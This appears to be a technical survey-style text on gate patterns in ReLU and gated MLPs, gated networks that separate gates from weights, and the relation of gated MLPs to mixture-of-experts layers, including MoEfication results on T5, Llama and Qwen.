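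In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) determine when the set of patterns stays the same under small changes to the weights. For one hidden layer without biases, let r be the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons. The set is stable exactly when every set of r neurons has linearly independent weight vectors. The example's gate vectors meet this condition because no two are parallel. Opposite vectors such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) do not meet it. Their two neurons are never on together, but tilting either vector slightly creates a thin wedge of inputs for which both are on. Finkel and colleagues also prove that, at any depth, the set of patterns is stable for almost all weights.

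The linear maps of different regions are closely related. In a network with one hidden layer, crossing a given neuron's boundary adds or removes the same rank-one matrix wherever the crossing takes place. Each region's matrix is therefore the sum of the rank-one matrices of the neurons active there. With m neurons, n inputs and p outputs, the matrices of all the regions together have at most m(n + p − 1) degrees of freedom, however many regions there are.

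### From step gates to ReGLU

The gated network most similar to a ReLU network uses a step function as its gate, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The gate pattern then fully determines the effective matrix. In the three-neuron layer with step gates, the input (2, 1) gives the matrix [[1, 1], [2, 0]] and the output (3, 4). Doubling the input doubles the output.

The drawback of step gates is that the output can jump at the boundaries. A ReLU neuron's output is zero at its own boundary, so its contribution grows gradually from there. A step-gated neuron adds its up value times its down vector as soon as the gate opens, and the up value need not be zero at that point. As the input crosses neuron 3's boundary at (1, 1), the output jumps from (2, 2) to (3, 3).

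ReGLU removes the jump, because the gate value starts from zero. The boundaries stay where they were, but the pattern no longer determines the matrix, because each open neuron's piece has the coefficient wᵢ·x. Inside a region, every entry of the matrix is a linear function of x, so the output is quadratic in x. This is why doubling (2, 1) quadrupled the ReGLU output. The pattern still determines a bilinear layer made of the open neurons, and the eigenvector method of Pearce and colleagues applies to that layer anywhere in the region.

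*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) illustrates the difference with plots of random four-neuron layers. Both surfaces have creases where neurons switch on or off, but between the creases the plain MLP's surface is flat and the gated layer's is curved. The title is a reply to Shazeer's remark about "divine benevolence", and it credits the square for gated layers' better scaling.

Two inputs can have different gate patterns and still have their outputs computed by the same formula. This happens when two ReGLU neurons have the same up vector, opposite gate vectors and opposite down vectors. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, their sum is (w·x)(v·x)d on both sides of the boundary, even though one gate closes where the other opens. SiLU satisfies the same identity. In an experiment in *CP-MLPs* (2026), ReGLU and SwiGLU layers with two neurons learned the product x₁x₂ almost to machine precision.

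No layer in that experiment reached such precision on x₁²x₂. ReGLU's pieces are purely quadratic, so they cannot form a cubic. A SiLU gate can supply the cubic term, but it also adds quadratic and higher-degree terms that a finite number of neurons cannot cancel exactly.

In a stack of ReGLU layers, the second layer's gate pre-activations are quadratic in the original input, so its boundaries are curved. Suppose that both first-layer gates are open wherever x₁ and x₂ are positive, and that a second-layer gate has pre-activation x₁² − 3x₁x₂ + x₂² there. That gate is open near either axis and closed around the diagonal, so a single gate pattern covers two separate wedges. The counting formulas and the guarantee of convexity therefore hold for one ReGLU layer but not for a stack. After L layers, the pieces can be polynomials of degree 2^L.

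### SwiGLU and GEGLU have only soft boundaries

SiLU and GELU have no corners. Both are analytic, meaning that near every point a power series equals the function exactly. If an analytic function is linear or quadratic on any patch, however small, the same formula holds everywhere. A SwiGLU or GEGLU layer therefore cannot be linear in one region and follow a different formula in the next. We can still record which gate pre-activations are positive, but the layer's output varies smoothly where one changes sign.

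SiLU and GELU soften the boundary to different degrees. The sigmoid factor in SiLU rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the gate pre-activation goes from about −2.2 to 2.2, and GELU's factor does the same between about −1.3 and 1.3. In the input space, SiLU's transition band has a width of 4.4 divided by the length of the gate vector, so longer gate vectors make the switch sharper. Doubling the input multiplies ReGLU's outputs by exactly four, but this does not hold for SwiGLU when gate pre-activations fall inside the band. In the three-neuron layer, doubling (2, 1) multiplies the two SwiGLU outputs by about 4.6 and 5.1.

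Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, explain smooth activation functions as a probabilistic version of ReLU. Since ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a ReLU neuron chooses between two functions, 0 and z. Now imagine that each input came from one of two Gaussian clouds of unit variance, one centered on the origin and the other on the neuron's weight vector w. The length of w and the bias b set how common each cloud is. Bayes' rule then gives

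P(second cloud | x) = e^z / (1 + e^z) = sigmoid(z), where z = w·x + b

A hard assignment picks the more probable cloud and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is ReLU. A soft assignment weights the two outputs by their probabilities and gives sigmoid(z)·z + (1 − sigmoid(z))·0, which is SiLU. Unlike the hard assignment, the soft one keeps information about how close the input was to the boundary.

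Balestriero and Baraniuk also connect the two with a parameter β that weighs the expected value of the choice against its entropy, or uncertainty. This gives z·sigmoid(ηz) with η = β/(1 − β), the same family that Pearce and colleagues used to remove TinyLlama's switch. The function is SiLU when β is ½ and approaches ReLU as β approaches 1.

The account was written for plain layers, where z is both the gate and the value, but it extends to gated ones. If the gate pre-activation g determines the choice between 0 and the product g·u, hard assignment gives ReGLU and soft assignment gives SwiGLU. Summing over the neurons shows that a SwiGLU layer's output is exactly the average output of all 2^m bilinear subnetworks, each weighted by the probability of its gate pattern. This holds for only one layer at a time, because the next layer is nonlinear and applying it to the averaged input does not give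 the average of its outputs.

The clouds are a device for deriving formulas, and the probabilities need not describe real data, so a sigmoid of 0.7 does not mean that some feature is present in the text with 70% probability. Each neuron has its own pair of clouds for the same input. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that the neurons' choices are independent if their weight vectors are orthogonal, which is impossible in a layer with more neurons than inputs.

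### Regions inside a transformer

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models apply RMSNorm before each MLP. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which we can absorb into the gate and up vectors. The division moves every input onto a sphere without changing its direction. Because the regions of a bias-free layer are cones, the division never changes the gate pattern, and every region still intersects the sphere.

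Normalization removes the effect of scale. Doubling the residual vector leaves the normalized vector, and hence the MLP's output, unchanged apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling a ReGLU layer's input would quadruple its output, but doubling the residual vector before normalization does not. In a SwiGLU layer, a longer residual vector cannot push the gates further from their soft boundaries. Only training can sharpen the gates, by lengthening the gate vectors or raising the normalization gains.

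Attention weights are smooth, nonlinear functions of the input, so even a transformer with ReLU MLPs is not piecewise linear in its token embeddings. The boundaries where a later layer's ReLUs switch on or off are curved in the space of embeddings. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) recovers linear regions by analyzing "tropical" transformers, in which attention makes a hard selection between positions. In its upper bound on the number of regions, these selections determine how that number grows with the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) finds that the number of linear regions a transformer can have grows exponentially with depth. Like the 2014 folding construction, these results concern what some choice of weights could achieve, and trained transformers may have far fewer regions.

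The gate patterns of a real model are easier to count one layer at a time, as a function of that layer's own input. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has 14,336 neurons in each MLP. That many gates have 2^14,336 combinations, or about 10^4,316. The bias-free formula, with m = 14,336 and n = 4,096, gives about 10^3,723 patterns that can occur. Geometry therefore rules out all but about one in every 10^593 combinations, but the patterns that remain are still far too many to list.

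The estimate assumes gate vectors in general position and inputs that can point in any direction. Real inputs probably occupy a much smaller part of the space, but even a 100-dimensional subspace would allow about 10²⁵⁶ patterns. Llama 3's training text had about 15 trillion tokens, so a pass through all of it could produce at most about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns in any one layer.

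## Networks that keep their gates separate from their weights

Inputs can have very different gate patterns even if the gates have learned nothing, because random hyperplanes also divide up the input space. All the learning could lie in the weights that the gates switch on and off. This is hard to test in an ordinary ReLU network, where each neuron uses the same weight vector to set its gate and to compute its linear output. Several groups have therefore built networks with separate parameters for the gates and the linear computation, so they can freeze or retrain either set alone.

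### Gates that never learn

Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, split the neuron in two. Their unit, which they call GaLU, computes

step(w·x) · (v·x)

This is the step-gated neuron described earlier, and setting v equal to w turns it back into a ReLU neuron. Gradient descent cannot train the gate vector w, because a small change to w almost never flips the gate and so the derivative is zero. Fiat and colleagues draw the gate vectors at random and keep them fixed.

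With one hidden layer, the remaining weights are easy to train because the output is linear in the vectors v. Fitting them is a linear regression on several copies of x, each set to zero when its gate is closed. Fiat and colleagues proved that about m/d neurons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to memorize m random examples with d numbers each. That is roughly one trainable weight per example, close to the minimum possible. The best guarantee they knew of for ReLU networks required about m²/d neurons.

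The theoretical guarantees are weaker for predicting new examples than for memorizing training examples. Fiat and colleagues show that random gates can compete with ReLU only when the ReLU network's weights barely move during training. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) trained both kinds of network to nearly 100% accuracy on the training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On new images, the network with frozen random gates reached about 96.5% accuracy and the ReLU network about 98.5%, so freezing the gates more than doubled the error.

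### A ReLU network as a sum over paths

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) separates gates from weights in a deep network by rewriting the network's output as a sum over paths. Each path starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each. The pre-activations of the neurons, and the output, are:

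- A: x₁ + x₂
- B: −x₁ + x₂
- C: 2A + B
- D: −A + 3B
- Output: 3C + D

On the right-hand sides, A to D stand for the neurons' values after the ReLU. Each of those values equals the pre-activation times a gate G, which is 1 or 0. Substituting this everywhere gives

output = 3G_C[2G_A(x₁ + x₂) + G_B(−x₁ + x₂)] + G_D[−G_A(x₁ + x₂) + 3G_B(−x₁ + x₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one per path. The path from x₁ through A and C contributes x₁G_AG_C times 1 × 2 × 3. The neural path feature is x₁G_AG_C, the input entry times the gates along the path, and the path value is 1 × 2 × 3, the product of the weights along it.

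| Path | Path value | Feature at (2, 1) | Feature at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, A, C | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, A, C | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| x₁, B, C | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, B, C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁, A, D | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, A, D | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁, B, D | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, B, D | 3 | 0 | 3 |

At (2, 1), neurons B and D are closed, so only two paths remain, and the output is 2 × 6 + 1 × 6 = 18. At (1, 3), every gate is open, and the eight products sum to 32.

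The output is the dot product of the features and the values, so all the switching is in the features. Unlike the features of a linear model, those of a ReLU network depend on the same weights as the values. The path values also cannot vary independently, because there are far more paths than weights. The network that Lakshminarayanan and Singh used on MNIST, with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, has about 210 billion paths to each output and only about 150,000 weights.

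Two inputs have similar path features if they have similar entries and open many of the same paths. The dot product of their features is x·x′ multiplied, for each hidden layer, by the number of neurons open on both inputs. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) share one open neuron in each layer, which gives 5 × 1 × 1 = 5. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call this similarity the neural path kernel. They prove that the neural tangent kernel is a constant times the neural path kernel in the limit of infinite width, if the gates are frozen and the initial weights are independent of them. Under these conditions, the gates influence training only through the overlap between the subnetworks that different inputs activate.

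### Keeping the gates and retraining the weights

The deep gated network makes it possible to study this algebra experimentally. It consists of two networks of the same shape. The feature network is an ordinary ReLU network, used only for its gates. The value network has its own weights and no activation function, and it multiplies each pre-activation by the matching gate from the feature network.

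Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared three ways of setting the gates. Random gates come from a feature network frozen at its initial weights. Jointly learned gates come from a feature network trained together with the value network, using a steep sigmoid instead of a step function so that gradients can pass. Copied gates come from a trained ReLU network, which is then frozen while a new value network trains from scratch. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, for training with SGD and with Adam. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

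| Network and dataset | Training | Random gates | Jointly learned gates | Copied gates | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 |
| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 |
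| Convolutional with pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

Gates copied from earlier in training worked less well. With the pooling network, accuracy rose steadily from 72% for gates taken after 10 epochs to 79.4% for gates taken after 60. Training therefore improves the gates, and the improvement carries over to new weights.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh go further and write that "almost all the information learnt" by a ReLU network is stored in its gates. The pooling network fits this claim best, since copied gates close 95% to 97% of the gap in test accuracy between random gates and the ordinary network. In the other rows they close 51% to 86%, with the smallest share for the convolutional network trained with SGD. These figures use the best test accuracy reached in each run, which somewhat overstates the accuracy in every column.

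The word "stored" is also a problem because the new value network trains on all the labeled images. The experiment shows that training can find good weights again once good gates are in place, but not that the original weights held little information. Even with random gates, training the weights brings the CIFAR-10 networks to between 59% and 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

In the reverse experiment, reported in *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze random weights in the value network of a convolutional model and trained only the gates. The model reached 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same design and 39% for a network with every gate permanently open. Learned gates alone therefore improve accuracy considerably, though they achieved somewhat less than learned weights with random gates did in a nearly identical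 network (59% to 65%). A fairer reading of the two experiments is that good gates are hard to replace, while good weights are easy to relearn given the gates and the data.

### Removing the image from the value network

Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022), in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, ran a stricter test of what information the gates carry. They fed the image only to the feature network and gave the value network an input of all ones for every image. Anything specific to the image could then reach the output only through the gates. They also reordered the gates across layers, for example using the third layer's gates in the first, and kept that order fixed while training the value network.

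A network with gates copied from VGG-16, a standard image classifier, reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for VGG-16 itself. Replacing the image with all ones gave 93.4%, and shuffling the layers as well gave 93.5%. For ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the original scored 94.0% and every variant scored between 93.5% and 93.9%.

The neural path kernel predicts this. It multiplies x·x′ by one overlap count per layer, and the order of the counts doesn't affect the product. With a constant input, x·x′ becomes constant too, but the overlap counts remain.

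The on-off states of a trained classifier contain enough information to classify an image almost as well as the full network does. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of the value network are the wrong place to look for meaningful features. That follows for value networks trained with separate gates, because they work equally well with their layers scrambled. It is less clear that the conclusion applies to an ordinary ReLU network, where the same weights produce both the values and the next layer's gates.

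### Gates from purely linear computations

Gates in a deep ReLU network are hard to describe because each one depends on all the gates below it. In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) removed the ReLUs from the feature network, which makes each gate pre-activation a linear function of the image at every layer. They call the result a deep linearly gated network.

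In such a network, each gate is open on one side of a flat boundary in the input space. A path is active where all its gates are open, so its active region is an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden layer, and is therefore convex. Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, point out that a path's active region in a ReLU network need not be convex. Their example is a path with one input that is active when the input is between 0.5 and 1.5 or between 2.5 and 3.5, but inactive between those two intervals.

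The simplification lowers accuracy on large networks. The next table gives the test accuracies, in percent, that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into a hundred classes.

| Network | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 93.6 | 73.4 | 94.0 | 72.7 |
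| Linear gates with max-pooling | 92.1 | 69.1 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| Linear gates | 87.0 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| No gates (deep linear) | 37.8 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 16.9 |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh report that linear gates recover more than 83.5% of the ordinary networks' performance. The gap looks larger when measured by error, which for VGG-16 doubles from 6.4% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and rises from 26.6% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, recovers much of the lost accuracy, but then the gates are no longer linear in the image. Still, the increase in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 38% to 87% comes entirely from switching linear computations on and off, with switches that are linear up to the final threshold.

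Yadav and colleagues found that a small five-layer convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 test images no worse with linear gates, scoring 73.2% against 72.2% with ReLU. The ReLU network fitted its training images better, at 96.3% against 85.3%. Linear gates may therefore lower test accuracy only when the ordinary network is strong enough to make use of more complicated gates.

Yadav and colleagues also examined how training changes where the gates are active. Their toy task places inputs on a circle, with a target that changes slowly on one half and quickly on the other. After training, both a ReLU network and a linearly gated one had many more active paths on the slow half. A network with frozen random gates took more than 2,000 training steps to reach a low error, far more than either of the others.

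A network with simple gates can still be complex. The region of inputs where each path is active has a short description, but the output sums all the active paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

### The neural race

The experiments so far compare networks after training. To explain why training favors some subnetworks over others, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) study gated deep linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*. These networks are built from linear layers, with gates that switch whole layers or connections on and off. The researcher specifies the gates for every training example as part of the dataset, so the network does not compute them from the input.

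When the gates are given, each pathway is a linear network that trains only on the examples on which it is active. For example, no linear function can compute XOR, which tests whether two binary inputs differ, but four linear pathways can if each is active on a different one of the four possible inputs. This gated network's training loss closely follows that of a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons, provided both start from small weights.

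The race appears in a larger task. There are M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and the network must connect any input kind to any output kind, which makes M² tasks. One design gives each task its own hidden pathway. Another sends all the tasks through the same one. Let P be the number of tasks that share a hidden pathway. Along one direction of the data, let a be the strength of the first and last layers and b that of the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues derive

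da/dt ∝ (√P/M²) · ab · (S − a²bD)

db/dt ∝ (P/M²) · a² · (S − a²bD)

where D is the variance of the input in that direction and S measures how strongly the input predicts the target. The bracket is the error that remains, and learning stops when it reaches zero.

With M = 10, going from separate pathways (P = 1) to a fully shared one (P = 100) multiplies the rate for the hidden layer by 100 and for the other two by 10. If a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown, leaving little error for them to reduce. Gradient descent therefore favors shared pathways even when separate ones would fit the training data equally well.

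Sharing also helps with untrained combinations of inputs and outputs. If the network maps every kind of input to the same internal representation, an output trained on some kinds of input also works for the rest. In the simulations of Saxe and colleagues, this generalization became reliable once each kind of input had been trained with about 40% of the outputs. They found nearly the same threshold with images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotations and permutations to create up to 10,000 tasks. The initial weights had to be small, because networks with large ones learned the trained combinations but failed on the others.

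### Finding the pathways in a ReLU network

Because Saxe and colleagues supply the gates, their theory does not determine which gates a network would learn. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to ReLU networks, which learn their own gates. We can make an exact gated linear copy of any ReLU network by running it, recording which neurons are on for each input, and using that record as the gates. This copy explains nothing, for the reason Sharkey gave about modifier vectors. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues therefore look for a copy that has only a few distinct pathways and reproduces the ReLU network's output throughout training.

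The first example from Jarvis and colleagues adds a third input to XOR. This input equals Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a linear boundary can separate the classes for any Δ above zero. They compared two gating schemes. One has a pathway for each class and uses the third input, while the other has a pathway for each example and solves the XOR. The ReLU network behaved like whichever scheme learned faster. The two schemes learn equally fast at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that value, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

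In the second example, the input names an object and one of three contexts. Some of the object's properties are correct in every context, and others in only one. The gated network that matched the ReLU network had one pathway that was always on and three more that were each on in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to one context. A gated network with single-context pathways also solved the task, but it learned more slowly and its loss followed a different curve.

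In this network, each context is identified by the one pathway that is off. The subnetwork for context 1 therefore consists of three pathways, all of which are also used in other contexts. The sharing increased with the number of contexts. With four or five, each contextual pathway was on in all contexts but one. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the pattern of sharing remained, but the first layer's neurons stayed on for every input, so that layer did no switching.

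They acknowledge that the method helps only if a few pathways are enough, because otherwise the pathways are as hard to interpret as the neurons. Someone also has to find the gating scheme. For these tasks the structure of the data suggested it, and a simple clustering method recovered it in the three-context case.

### From separate gates to gated MLPs

Like a GaLU neuron, a neuron in a gated MLP has one vector for the gate and another for the value. The results above may still not carry over to language models, because the accuracies come from image classifiers with at most a hundred classes and the race results come from tasks designed to have a known structure. The architectures also differ in ways that matter for the central claim.

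If we repeat the constant-input experiment on a ReGLU layer by feeding a constant to its up projection, every up value becomes a fixed number. We can absorb each number into the corresponding down vector, which leaves a plain ReLU MLP. In Shazeer's comparison, ReLU layers did only slightly worse than ReGLU layers of equal size, so a transformer can use constant up values and still perform nearly as well. But a ReLU gate value also depends on how far the gate pre-activation is above zero, whereas the gates in the image experiments were only on or off. Shazeer's result does not show that a language model could work with constant up values and on/off gates.

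In an intact gated MLP, the gate and up projections both take the input x, so the up value can carry information about x that a gate's on-off state omits. Freezing a gate pattern and retraining the up and down vectors would therefore not isolate the information in the gates unless the up projection also stopped receiving x.

In a transformer, gates also depend on the other weights in earlier layers. The feature network of a deep gated network takes no input from the value network, so its gates stay the same when the value weights are retrained. In a transformer, the up and down vectors of one layer contribute to the residual stream that the next layer's gate vectors read, so retraining them changes later gate patterns even if every gate vector is frozen. Repeating the copied-gates experiment on a SwiGLU model would therefore require running a frozen copy of the whole model to supply gates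 to the new one.

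## Gated neurons compared with routed experts

Many large language models replace some or all of their MLPs with mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers. Each MoE layer contains smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router whose only function is to pick a few of them for each token. A gated MLP has no router, but the sum over its neurons closely resembles a sum over experts, and several groups have used this resemblance to convert trained MLPs into MoE layers.

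### A gated MLP written as a mixture

The router has one vector rᵢ for each expert and gives expert i the score rᵢ·x. Let T(x) be the set of the k experts with the highest scores. The layer computes

MoE(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The weights pᵢ(x) are a softmax of the selected scores, so they are positive and add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(rᵢ·x) / Σ exp(rⱼ·x), summed over the experts j in T(x)

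*GatePro* (2025) uses this form. Some models take the softmax over all the experts before selecting which ones to run. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also describes layers with a "generalist" expert that runs on every token.

The sum over the neurons of a gated MLP is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ a(wᵢ·x) (dᵢvᵢᵀ)x

A gated MLP can be written as a mixture of experts in which each neuron is an expert that applies the rank-one matrix dᵢvᵢᵀ. The neuron's gate value is the expert's weight, and its gate vector wᵢ is the router vector. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) derives this form for SwiGLU and calls the experts "neuron experts". *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) also describes gated layers as mixtures of rank-one linear experts.

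Any gated MLP can be rewritten this way, even one with random weights, so the rewriting is not evidence that neurons specialize. It also has no selection step, because the sum includes every neuron. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) distinguishes dense gating, which gives every expert a weight, from sparse gating, which runs only the top k experts. A gated MLP is closer to dense gating.

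### What the shared formula leaves out

A router selects a fixed number of experts, so whether it selects one expert depends on the scores of the others, whereas each neuron's gate depends only on its own pre-activation. Suppose the gate vectors of the three-neuron layer were used as router vectors, and the router selected the two neurons with the highest scores. At (2, 1), the scores are 2, 1 and −1, so the router selects neurons 1 and 2. At (1, 3), the scores are 1, 3 and 2, so it selects neurons 2 and 3. It leaves out neuron 1, even though the same score of 1 was high enough for neuron 2 at (2, 1). With ReGLU gates, all three neurons are open at (1, 3) because all three scores are positive.

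A closed ReGLU gate means that the input has no positive component along the gate vector. Because routed experts compete for selection, an unselected expert means only that k others scored higher. Editing one feature of the input can therefore remove an expert whose own score has not changed. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) cites a conversion method that instead applies a threshold to router scores, so the number of active experts can vary.

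An unselected expert contributes exactly zero, so deleting it cannot change the layer's output on that input. Deleting a neuron with a closed SwiGLU gate usually changes the output slightly. Because unselected experts contribute exactly zero, the output can jump when one expert replaces another in the selection, as it can with step gates. In the two-place example, neurons 1 and 3 tie with a score of 1 at the input (1, 2). The output there is about (0.81, 1.46) if neuron 1 is selected and (0.54, 2.00) if neuron 3 is selected.

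Routing also selects neurons in whole blocks, which leaves far fewer combinations. Mixtral-8x7B runs two of eight experts per token, so each layer has 28 possible selections. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128, which gives about 1.4 × 10¹². Both numbers are far smaller than the roughly 10^3,723 gate patterns that are geometrically possible in one layer of Llama 3 8B. An expert selection also determines less of the layer's computation than a gate pattern does. Each selected expert is itself a nonlinear MLP, so knowing the selection does not give us an effective matrix.

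The separate router is a smaller difference than it appears, because W_gate already works as a linear router with one row per neuron. W_gate holds a third of a gated MLP's weights, and the MLP uses all of them on every input. An expert with 1,000 gated neurons has 3,000 neuron vectors but only one router vector, so routing takes little compute but cannot score each neuron separately. The router can therefore leave out an expert in which one neuron would have been strongly active.

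Finally, most MoE training adds pressure to use all the experts. Without it, the router may send most tokens to a few of them. Cheng and colleagues give the usual penalty, which is proportional to

N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight it gives that expert. With two experts and one place, an even split gives a value of 1 and sending everything to one expert gives 2. Ordinary gated MLPs have no such term. An expert's mixture of topics may therefore partly reflect the need to fill a quota, which is a reason for caution in naming it after the text it receives.

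In *PolyGLU*, Medeiros (2026) trained a 597-million-parameter model with a router inside each gated neuron that chose among four activation functions for the gate. There was no balancing penalty. The choices became almost deterministic, with an average entropy of 0.03% of the maximum. The training schedule encouraged this by lowering the temperature of the choice from 1 to 0.1. Repeating one choice is harmless because a neuron that always uses GELU still uses all its weights, whereas an expert that never runs leaves its weights unused.

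Exact zeros and large blocks matter most for tracing a computation, because they let us list the selected weights and remove the rest without approximation. Competition between experts matters when we compare inputs, since a change in one expert's score can change whether another runs.

### MoEfication: sorting neurons into experts

If neurons in a trained MLP tend to be active in groups, we should be able to sort them into experts after training and run only the relevant ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this in *MoEfication* on T5, a family of language models with plain ReLU MLPs. In a T5-Large model fine-tuned for a task, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons.

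Zhang and colleagues used two methods to divide each layer into experts of 32 neurons. One clustered neurons with similar input vectors. The other built a graph whose edges recorded how strongly each pair of neurons activated together, then cut it into equal groups with strong internal connections. Neither method changed any weights, and running all the experts reproduced the original output.

The simplest of the routers tested averaged the input vectors in each expert and compared the average with x. A small network trained to predict the sum of each expert's positive activations did better. An oracle computed these sums exactly and picked the highest. This saves no computation, but it shows how well a router could do.

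With the graph-based groups and the trained router, models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their MLP parameters. Larger models needed a smaller fraction. The table shows accuracy in percent for T5-Large with 20% of its neurons selected. SST-2 tests sentiment classification, MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

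| Grouping | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Oracle | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar input vectors | Oracle | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Similar input vectors | Trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Active together | Oracle | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Active together | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

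Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformer MLPs "are naturally mixtures of experts", but their results with random groups weaken that conclusion. With an oracle router, random groups came within about two points of the best groups on every task, so most of the result follows from how few neurons are active, whether or not those neurons form functional groups. Grouping helped more with the trained router, perhaps because a coherent group is easier to predict.

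The experts were also used unevenly. In T5-Small, with 20% of experts selected per input, some ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. The rarely used experts received inputs that resembled one another, as we would expect if they were specialized, but the most used experts did not.

BERT uses GELU, which does not output exactly zero for ordinary negative inputs, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps. After that, 30% to 40% of the neurons were enough to recover 97% of performance. This result does not show whether the same would hold for SwiGLU models that keep their original activation function.

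### The same conversion on SwiGLU models

The most direct attempts on SwiGLU models have not reproduced the 2021 result. *ExpertWeaver* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) converted Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B without training. It recorded gate values on 42 tasks and measured how much each neuron's average varied from task to task. In each layer, it grouped the neurons with the highest average activity into shared experts, which always run, and clustered the rest into routed experts.

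Each routed expert's router vector is the average of its neurons' gate vectors, so the expert's score is the average of their gate pre-activations. This score can be low even when one neuron has a large positive pre-activation, if the other pre-activations are strongly negative.

Dropping 25% of the neurons in this way lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 72.8% to 60.4% for Llama and from 75.2% to 67.0% for Qwen. Selecting neurons individually and keeping only the half with the largest gate values lowered accuracy much less, to 68.2% and 72.9%, despite dropping twice as many neurons. Part of the difference comes from the router, because it selected blocks using averaged gate vectors, while the selection of single neurons used exact gate values.

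In *DOT-MoE*, Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to learn the groups and the router together. During training, they compared the converted model's predictions with those of the original, whose weights stayed frozen. A balancing procedure kept each expert at 128 neurons. They then trained the converted models on a further 1.2 billion tokens, this time updating the weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

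| Model | MLP neurons used per token | Original | Converted, weights frozen | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25% | 76.6 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | 79.4 | 59.8 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 80.6 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 80.6 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

With half its neurons, the converted Qwen model keeps about 90% of the original's accuracy but only about 81% of the original's margin over chance, because random guessing would average 37.5% on these benchmarks. With a quarter of its neurons, it keeps about 60% of that margin.

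The comparison with MoEfication is not entirely fair to SwiGLU, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one task and measured it on that task, while the newer conversions have to preserve a general-purpose model. Training on 7 billion tokens raised the converted Llama 3 to 71.0%, but it also changed the weights, so the experts were no longer just groups of the original neurons.

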